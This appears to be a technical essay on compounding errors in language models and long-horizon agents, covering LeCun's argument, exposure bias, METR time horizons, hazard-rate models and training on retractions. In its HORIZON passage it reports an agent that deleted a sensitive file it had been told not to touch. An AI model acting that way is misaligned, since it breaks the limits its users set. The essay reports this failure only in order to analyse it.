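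LeCun showed the slide again at New York University in September 2025, with a note that the formula assumes independent errors (*SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun, 2025). According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), he had already called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself. The slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University omit the formula.

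It rests on two assumptions: errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and the model can never undo one.

### Slips and fatal errors

Whether an error can be undone depends on what counts as an error. If a token is an error only when no continuation could still produce a correct answer, then no error can be undone. But under this definition, a wrong line in a calculation is not an error if the model can still write that the line is wrong and redo it. Errors in this sense may be very rare, and their rate can't be inferred from how often a model picks a wrong token.

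If every wrong token or step counts as an error, a rate of 1% is plausible, but the model may be able to repair many of these errors. The argument looks strong only if we use this rate and also assume that no error can be repaired.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, restates the premise that a model cannot undo its own early error. A model can't delete tokens it has already generated, but it can contradict them later, and a coding agent can overwrite a bad file. One participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made the related objection that text may be unlike the training data and still be coherent and true.

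### Does the error rate stay constant?

Independence matters less than the 2025 slide suggests. Let $e_t$ be the probability of a fatal error at token $t$, given that none has occurred before. Then, however the errors depend on each other,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t).$$

The success rate decays exponentially with output length if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level. If $e_t$ falls as $0.5/t$, making a long output ten times longer only cuts the success rate to about a third of its previous value. If $e_t$ falls fast enough, for example as $1/t^2$, the success rate levels off above zero.

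One reason $e_t$ can fall is that tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks never cause an error and the other half cause one at 2% of tokens, the average error rate at the first token is 1%, so LeCun's formula predicts 0.7% success at 500 tokens. The actual success rate is about 50%, because the easy tasks all succeed and nearly all the hard ones fail. Mistakes bunched in this way also made the quadratic bound too pessimistic.

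Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proved a version of the pessimistic result that does not require independence. An output is acceptable if its distance from a reference answer stays within some tolerance. Suppose that, as long as the output is still acceptable, each new token has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of exceeding the tolerance by itself. The chance that an output of $L$ tokens is acceptable is then at most

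$$\gamma(L)\,\exp(-\varepsilon L),$$

where $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1 and gets smaller as earlier deviations make new errors more likely.

The theorem assumes that the error rate stays above some minimum and that later tokens never reduce the distance from the reference. Majumdar suggests the number of failed tests as a possible distance for code, but a coding agent reduces that number every time it fixes a bug. The result therefore applies to an agent that can't repair its work. Majumdar also shows that the decay is slower when a checker corrects deviations along the way. Such a checker should help more with code, where nearby text is often enough to find an error, than with poetry, where quality depends on the whole poem.

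A different reply is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the $n$ tokens of an output into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine. Their formula has a separate error rate for each group:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

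They estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key. In one study they cite, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens correlated strongly with its performance on other tasks (about 0.96 in absolute value), while how well it predicted the other 91% had almost no correlation with that performance.

Long outputs can still fail almost every time when only a small share of their tokens are key. If 9% of the tokens in a 500-token answer are key, there are 45 of them. If the overall error rate is still 1% and all the errors fall on those 45, each has an error rate of 11%. The answer is then correct about 0.5% of the time, slightly less often than if the errors were spread evenly over all 500 tokens. The decay slows only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the output length, $n$. If $k$ grows with the logarithm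 of $n$, the success rate falls as a power of the length. If $k$ stops growing and errors on the other tokens become negligible, the success rate levels off.

Arbuzov and colleagues present this slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates on a single benchmark. Slower growth is plausible for an essay that elaborates one thesis, but it seems less likely for a programming job in which every new feature requires new decisions.

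### A model with recovery

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which an agent is either on track or off track. At each step, an agent on track leaves it with probability $e$, and an agent off track returns with probability $r$. If it starts on track, the probability that it is off track after $t$ steps is

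$$\frac{e}{e+r}\left[1-(1-e-r)^t\right].$$

The table shows the chance of being on track for $e = 0.01$.

| Steps | No recovery ($r=0$) | $r=0.01$ | $r=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 50% | 95% |

With $r = 0.2$, a detour lasts five steps on average, and the agent is off track about 5% of the time, however long the task is. Recovery helps more on long tasks than a lower error rate does. Without recovery, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors ($e = 0.001$) has a 61% chance of being on track after 500 steps but only a 0.7% chance after 5,000.

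This calculation suits tasks where only the final state matters, such as whether a finished program works. It also assumes that every error can be repaired. Suppose instead that one error in 100 cannot be repaired and the agent recovers from the others with $r = 0.2$. It is then on track about 91% of the time after 500 steps, but only about 37% after 10,000. The probability of being on track again decays exponentially, with a half-life of about 7,300 steps instead of 69. LeCun's formula therefore still applies to errors that the agent cannot repair, and the rarer those errors are, the longer the output can be before they become a problem.

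The return probability may also fall as an agent spends longer off track, for example because it has written more code based on a false assumption. Miranda reports no data, so error rates measured over long tasks are needed to tell whether real agents behave like this model. A pure-imitation agent also needs a source for its ability to return, such as repairs in its demonstrations or pretraining text.

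### Earlier work on exposure bias

Researchers on language generation call this problem exposure bias. During training the model receives only correct preceding text, but in use it receives its own output. In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling, which sometimes gives the model its own last prediction during training instead of the recorded word, and does so more often as training goes on.

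In scheduled sampling, however, the training target is still the next word in the recording. If the recording says "two cups of tea" and the model has produced "a" instead of "two", the target is still "cups". With DAgger, an expert would supply the target, which would be "cup". Scheduled sampling therefore exposes the model to its own mistakes without reliably training it to continue correctly after them.

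Later studies disagreed about how serious exposure bias was. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al., 2021) compared how language models continued human-written openings and openings the models had generated themselves. The model-written openings did only limited harm, and the harm didn't seem to grow as the text went on. The paper attributed this to the models' ability to recover.

Arora and colleagues (2022) found instead in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that accumulated errors could grow nearly as fast as the square of the text's length. When the model always chose the most likely token, exposure bias led to over 70% more errors. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, predicted this accumulation poorly because it measures only the average error per step when the preceding text is correct.

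How a model chooses tokens may explain part of the disagreement. A model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next one more likely, much as the car in the yellow-light example keeps braking. Random sampling gives the model some chance of ending the repetition.

### Failures that start in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept the arithmetic of accumulating errors but consider it a shallow objection. The objection assumes that the model predicts the next token well whenever the preceding text is correct. If so, the model has learned a good plan and only fails to carry it out, and a program that checks each step and backtracks might fix the errors. They argue instead that training on correct preceding text can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor.

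They demonstrated this with a simple path-finding task. The task uses a graph with $d$ separate arms of equal length extending from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the center and a goal at the end of one arm. The model must output the path from the center to the goal, node by node. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, since only one path leads from there to the center.

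During training, though, the model is given the correct path up to the node it has to predict. After the first node on the arm, it can find each next node by looking up the one connection that leads outward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the choice of arm still requires planning, and the model has to learn it from the first node alone.

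This makes learning much harder. If the backward search takes five operations and each has ten candidates, there are 100,000 possible combinations. A model that gets four of the five operations right will usually still predict the wrong first node, so it earns no partial credit.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, including the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a Mamba model, which is not a transformer. The models fitted all 200,000 training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about $1/d$ of the time, the same rate as picking one of the $d$ arms at random. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

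Making the models output the path in reverse greatly improved the results, even for models trained from scratch. Another method hid the correct path during training and had the model predict all the nodes from the prompt alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

The error in this task happens at the first node of the arm, and a longer arm doesn't add further mistakes, so the error does not compound. It also appears on held-out demonstrations. But a program that checks and backtracks can't extract a plan the model never learned. At best, it could try the arms one by one.

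An agent can learn the missing steps one at a time if the expert's transcript traces the path back from the goal before giving the answer. A transcript that contains only the final actions may leave the agent with the same problem as in the path-finding task, which is another reason to include the expert's reasoning in the training data.

### Tasks that combine many steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun cites next to the formula in his slides, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. All three tasks require combining many simple operations, and accuracy fell sharply as the problems got larger. Training GPT-3 on written-out intermediate steps helped with problems of the sizes in its training data but did not generalize well to larger ones.

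Dziri and colleagues also proved that errors accumulate when a model applies an imperfect operation repeatedly. Their result resembles the two-state calculation. If each operation fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and a wrong intermediate value leads back to the right one with probability $c$, the long-run error rate is about $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+c)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.0001$, this rate is about 99%.

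A small $c$ is reasonable when a model multiplies without checking its work, because a wrong carry rarely cancels out by chance. A model that checks its result by another method, or uses a calculator, is much more likely to recover the right value.

Later work overcame some of these limits without rewards. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model than GPT-3, on worked multiplications and gradually removed the intermediate steps from the training examples. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps, whereas standard training failed beyond four digits. All the training was supervised, so the earlier failure was not a general limit of imitation.

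Mathematics is a harder test because an olympiad proof is a long output that one unrepaired gap can invalidate. LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and math among the things that autoregressive language models are not good for. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) lists winning the International Mathematical Olympiad among the things AI can do. The success of language models at this level is strong evidence against a general limit on generating text token by token. It is weaker evidence about agents trained only by imitation, because these models also learned by reinforcement learning.

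In the Brown lecture, LeCun criticizes language-model agents for a different reason. He says they map states directly to actions and cannot imagine what an action will do. However, a model can write down what it expects a command to do before running it, and the quality of that prediction then matters more than the model producing it token by token.

The interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses a limitation closer to covariate shift. Developers train models on experts' answers to common questions, but a long tail of questions always remains outside the training, and LeCun says that models respond to these with nonsense. This leads to compounding error only when an agent's own actions take it into that tail and it cannot return.

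## How error rates of language models change over long tasks

If an agent has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of making a fatal error at every step, it completes $H$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, the formula behind LeCun's argument. Solving for $H$ gives the length of task that it completes with a success rate of $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, this is close to $0.69/\varepsilon$.

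| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this arithmetic. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. Scores on short questions can therefore level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling. Both this conclusion and LeCun's assume that the error rate stays constant throughout the task, but it did not stay constant in the paper's own experiments.

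### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that tested only how well a model carries out a plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between -99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the information the model needed.

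They measured *task accuracy*, the share of runs without any mistake so far, and *turn accuracy*, the share of runs in which the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A single mistake therefore doesn't lower turn accuracy later unless it makes the model worse at adding.

The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. This implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, well above its error rate on the first turn. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

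The decline could have come from the growing length of the transcript or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

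Increasing model size solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of learning to predict text, since a model that continues its context in the most likely way will follow a record full of wrong answers with more wrong answers. The learner in the sequence-labeling example kept applying a correct rule to a wrong input, whereas here the model also gets worse at applying the rule.

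The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that the reinforcement learning that trained them to reason may also have shifted them from producing likely continuations toward producing correct results. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that do not reason, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Neither asking those models to check their own answers nor having them write out their steps fully solved the problem.

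Which explanation is right matters for pure imitation, because any agent can work with a shortened history, however it was trained, but changing the model's goal may require rewards. No experiment in the paper separates the two explanations. The comparison is also not between imitation and reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which showed the effect, had also had some reinforcement learning.

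Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get past six. With it, and with reinforcement learning, the numbers were far higher:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Equivalent constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
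| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. It counts only errors that remain in the answer, since a model may catch others while it reasons. The models are from 2025. Adding numbers is a favorable case, because a model can sum them in any order or in groups.

### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come with a step count, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their length by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, professionals complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each AI agent attempts the same tasks about six times. METR then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve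 crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

In early 2025, the longest 50% time horizon was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

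By then METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment that METR's staff published that November, used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the achievable length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

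The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for error in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that other reasonable choices of curve could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon to up to twice its value.

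The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, then increases steadily. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

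These results are strong evidence that errors need not stop language models from doing long tasks. They are much weaker evidence about imitation, because developers also trained all these recent models by reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, to reinforcement learning. The models did worse on the tasks in the same update that require judgment. For example, METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful.

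### Is the risk of failure constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-rate model to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, which survival analysts call a constant *hazard rate*. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks.

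The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a quarter of its 50% horizon and within the margin of error of the predicted third. Ord found that the constant-rate curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. He took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

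People's success rate in METR's data did not fit the pattern of a constant hazard rate. It fell to 50% for tasks of about an hour and a half, which would imply a rate below 1% for 12-hour tasks if the hazard were constant, but the observed rate was still above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same data:

$$S(t) = \exp\left[-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right].$$

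Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The hazard rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower overall failure rates but not a lower $\kappa$.

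This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. The table shows how much the predictions for an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours depend on $\kappa$.

| Shape | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 160-hour tasks |
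|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate ($\kappa=1$) | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| Typical AI model ($\kappa=0.6$) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |
| People ($\kappa=0.37$) | 2 hours | 1.5 seconds | 31% |

Most of the data lie near the middle of these curves, so estimates far from it, such as the 1.5 seconds, are too unreliable to take literally. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

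### Why the curve may mislead

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that the risk falls *during* a task, because it compares different tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length. A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the risk seem to fall even if it is constant within each task, as in the earlier example in which half of all tasks never caused an error. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

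METR's repeated runs confirm that a model's success rate varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it had a 50% chance on each task, six runs would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ below 1 can come from tasks whose risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works. The curve alone therefore can't determine which of these is happening, and Hamilton's result is compatible with all three.

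Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task with the same rate succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If the risk rises during a task, a single run reaches that total risk in less than two hours.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the best models, the matching length was typically only about 1.3 to 1.4 times the original, rather than twice, which points to a rising risk. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling risk. However, the evidence for a rise is uneven. In the newer of METR's two datasets, nine of the ten best models showed a rise in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

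Another possible explanation is that long tasks are harder from the start. The calculation assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If it is harder, the data look the same as if the risk rose during the task. Zhao shows that data on whether each task succeeded or failed usually cannot distinguish these explanations, whatever statistical method is used.

To test the assumption, Zhao used a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients and had to work out

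$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

for 24 or 48 steps. The longer version began with exactly the same 24 steps as the shorter one. Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In a later trial, runs that were correct up to step 18 failed within the next six steps 1.8% of the time in the short version and 13.4% of the time in the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points.

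The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, they added 144 tokens, far fewer than it usually takes to degrade a model's use of its context.

The risk of error also rose within a run. If the second half of the chain had been no more error-prone than the first, Qwen3-8B would have completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points more often than it did in the first experiment. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, the gap was 13 points. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rates returned to those of the short version. Splitting a long task at an intermediate result can therefore keep the error rate down, provided something can verify that result.

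Self-conditioning on wrong answers cannot be the main cause here, because Zhao calculated the failure rates only from runs whose earlier values were all correct, so the answer contained no earlier mistakes to copy. Both models also reason before answering, like the Qwen3 models that resisted planted errors, and their training went beyond imitation. Rising error rates in language models seem to have at least two sources, the model's earlier mistakes and the length of the task. The experiment covers a single artificial task without tools or feedback, so we can't use it to estimate how large either effect is in a coding agent.

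### Where agents break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for breakdowns in more realistic settings. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens short tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They measured success at increasing task lengths for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, whose training included reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

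In all four settings, success dropped sharply once the tasks passed a certain length. The agents held up longest on operating systems and databases, while on websites and with the robot arms a small increase was enough. The success rates for the robot arms at four increasing lengths were:

| Model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

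If each level added one more subtask, and the subtasks failed independently at the initial rate, GPT-5-mini's success rate would still be 74% at the fourth level. Combining subtasks made the work harder in a way that the rate on a single subtask doesn't measure.

The design of the robot task explains some of this. The model wrote a complete plan of movements in advance, and the simulator then carried it out. The model received no feedback when a gripper missed a cube, so it could not try again. An agent that receives feedback after each action is more likely to recover.

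The results for websites and operating systems have a different weakness. Wang and colleagues built the longer tasks from short ones that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so part of the later decline would have appeared even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

The researchers also had a language model classify what went wrong in more than 3,100 failed runs. On a sample of 40, its labels agreed well with a human expert's. About 72.5% of the failures arose while the agent was carrying out the task, for example from a bad plan, a misread instruction or an earlier mistake that it built on. The rest involved lost information, false assumptions, or instructions that the agent stopped following. In one type of failure, an operating-system command failed without an error message, and the agent continued with commands that depended on it. In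 another, an agent told not to touch sensitive files later deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context.

The first case is classical compounding error, in which the agent builds on an earlier mistake. In the second, the agent instead forgot a constraint, and it had more time to forget because the task was long. Both lower the success rate on long tasks, but training an agent to repair its mistakes would mainly help with the first.

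Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems and that agents need better planning, checking and memory. These may well help, but the performance curves compare only two models and do not test the effect of size, which was large in the adding task.

### Do failures cluster?

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey based on a collection of 1,547 papers, treat independent errors at a constant rate as a null model, meaning a simple baseline against which to compare real behavior. They argue that failures actually cluster, and they rely mainly on three studies:

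- According to their summary, *Strained Coherence* found that coding agents show measurable signs of trouble before they fail.
- TRAJEVAL, a method that divided 16,758 recorded runs of coding agents into stages, located many failures at one stage. Even capable models found the right part of the code and then failed to fix it.
- In Vending-Bench, models managed a simulated vending-machine business in runs that could exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered.

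The first two findings count against a constant rate. If an observer can tell from the transcript that a failure is coming, the risk is higher at that moment than at others. If failures concentrate at one stage, the risk differs between stages.

Vending-Bench is weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues suggest. They contrast its two kinds of outcome, profit or collapse, with the smooth decay that independent errors would produce. But the smooth curve is an average over many runs. A constant risk of an irreversible mistake would also split individual runs into good and disastrous ones, as on the path along the cliff, where the risk is the same at every step and each run either goes perfectly or ends in a fall.

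The meltdowns show that recovery can be rare even for models that act sensibly most of the time. Chen and colleagues also report no clear connection between the meltdowns and the model's context window filling up. Lack of memory is thus an unlikely explanation, but an early error in the transcript may have made later ones more likely, as in the experiments with planted errors. Testing this would require recording when each meltdown began and what the transcript contained at that point, then restarting the agent from the same situation with the mistakes removed.

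## How demonstrations can teach recovery from mistakes

Covariate shift does harm only in states that the training data do not cover, so one remedy is to add those states to the data. When a teacher mistypes a command, reads the error message and then runs the right command, the training data include the state after the typo, labeled with the correction. Pomerleau created such states deliberately by shifting camera images, and roboticists do so by adding noise to an expert's commands.

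Suppose a developer collects 10,000 transcripts of 50 turns each from a teacher that breaks an import about once in 1,000 turns and then fixes it. The transcripts will contain about 500 examples of that repair. If the teacher never made mistakes, there would be no examples of it, no matter how many transcripts the developer collected.

But the transcript also contains the mistake, and the logarithmic loss trains the learner to predict it. In the earlier model of an agent that is either on track or off track, a perfect copy leaves the track and returns to it at the same rates as the teacher. A teacher that errs on 5% of turns and returns with probability 0.5 per turn is on track about 91% of the time. A learner that returned at the same rate but erred on only 1% of turns would be on track about 98% of the time. To get closer to this, developers can *mask* the mistaken action, which means switching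 off the loss on it. The mistake stays in the learner's input history, but the learner isn't trained to produce it.

### What pretraining text contains

Debugging threads, revision histories and worked solutions with corrections contain recoveries from mistakes, so a language model may have trained on many of them before fine-tuning, though how many is mostly conjecture. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suspect that mistakes followed immediately by corrections are rare in web text, because people who notice an error while writing an article delete it.

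*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 200,000 randomly chosen documents from two collections of mathematical text. Both backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working) and verification (checking an intermediate result) were infrequent. This is weak evidence about code, where a single forum thread may contain a failing program, its error message and the fix. Infrequent patterns can also be numerous in a large collection. If one document in 1,000 contained a correction, a billion documents would include a million with corrections.

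Pretraining produces some ability to correct errors. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested OLMo-2 models, saved at various points during pretraining, on examples with planted errors. The models showed at least some ability to correct themselves in about 64% of task attempts. With more pretraining, they became more accurate and pointed out errors explicitly more often. The paper does not identify which training data are responsible, so it is only a plausible guess that debugging threads and revisions teach this skill.

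Planted errors may also be easier for a model to correct than its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's text. The paper measured this blind spot at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Training on debugging threads might even contribute to it, since the person who posts the broken code is usually not the one who fixes it.

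The paper instead points to the scarcity of words that introduce a correction, such as "but" or "however", in post-training data. When the researchers inserted such a word after an error, the models often corrected the error. The models apparently had the ability to correct errors but rarely started to do so unprompted. If so, demonstrations may only need to make models more likely to start a correction. However, the evidence linking this behavior to the training data is correlational and doesn't rule out other causes.

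### Training on mistakes and retractions

Ye and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about web text by generating all their training data. They trained language models from scratch on math word problems whose solutions compute one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the calculations easy. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

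The researchers inserted a mistake at the start of each sentence with a fixed probability. Each mistake named a quantity that could not yet be computed and was followed by a marker retracting it. They kept the number of training tokens constant, so training data with more mistakes contained fewer problems. They also tried a cruder version that requires no understanding of the problem, because it uses a quantity from later in the same solution as the mistake. The table shows accuracy averaged over all their tests.

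| Insertion rate | Real mistakes | Real mistakes, masked | Crude mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | – | – |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 74.6% |

The gains were largest on hard problems. In one version of the task, training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose from 78% with no mistakes in the training data to 94% with an insertion rate of 50%.

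Masking made almost no difference to accuracy, even when half the steps contained an error. Ye and colleagues explain this with the example of a step that has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. At an error rate of 50%, each correct continuation has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favors the most likely continuation still starts correctly. At an insertion rate of 20%, the trained models retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. A model that sampled its words in proportion to their probabilities would make many more of the mistakes it had learned, so masking would matter more.

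The same reasoning probably explains why the crude mistakes became so harmful at 50%. The wrong continuations come from the few later steps in a solution, so each one is fairly likely. Some of these steps are correct, because the model could already have computed that quantity, and retracting them teaches it to reject correct steps.

Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. The researchers could tell with 99% accuracy from a model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to compute, even if the model had trained only on correct solutions. They used this signal to make the model redo any sentence that seemed wrong. On one of the hardest tests, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while models trained on data that included retractions reached up to 95%.

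Adding the retractions after pretraining worked less well. Ye and colleagues started with a model trained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which changes only a small number of parameters, but got no significant improvement. Full fine-tuning worked, but it took as many tokens as the original training. They conclude that retractions belong in the pretraining data. That may be too strong for ordinary language models, whose training text is far more varied than a set of flawless solutions.

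### Learning the habit of backtracking

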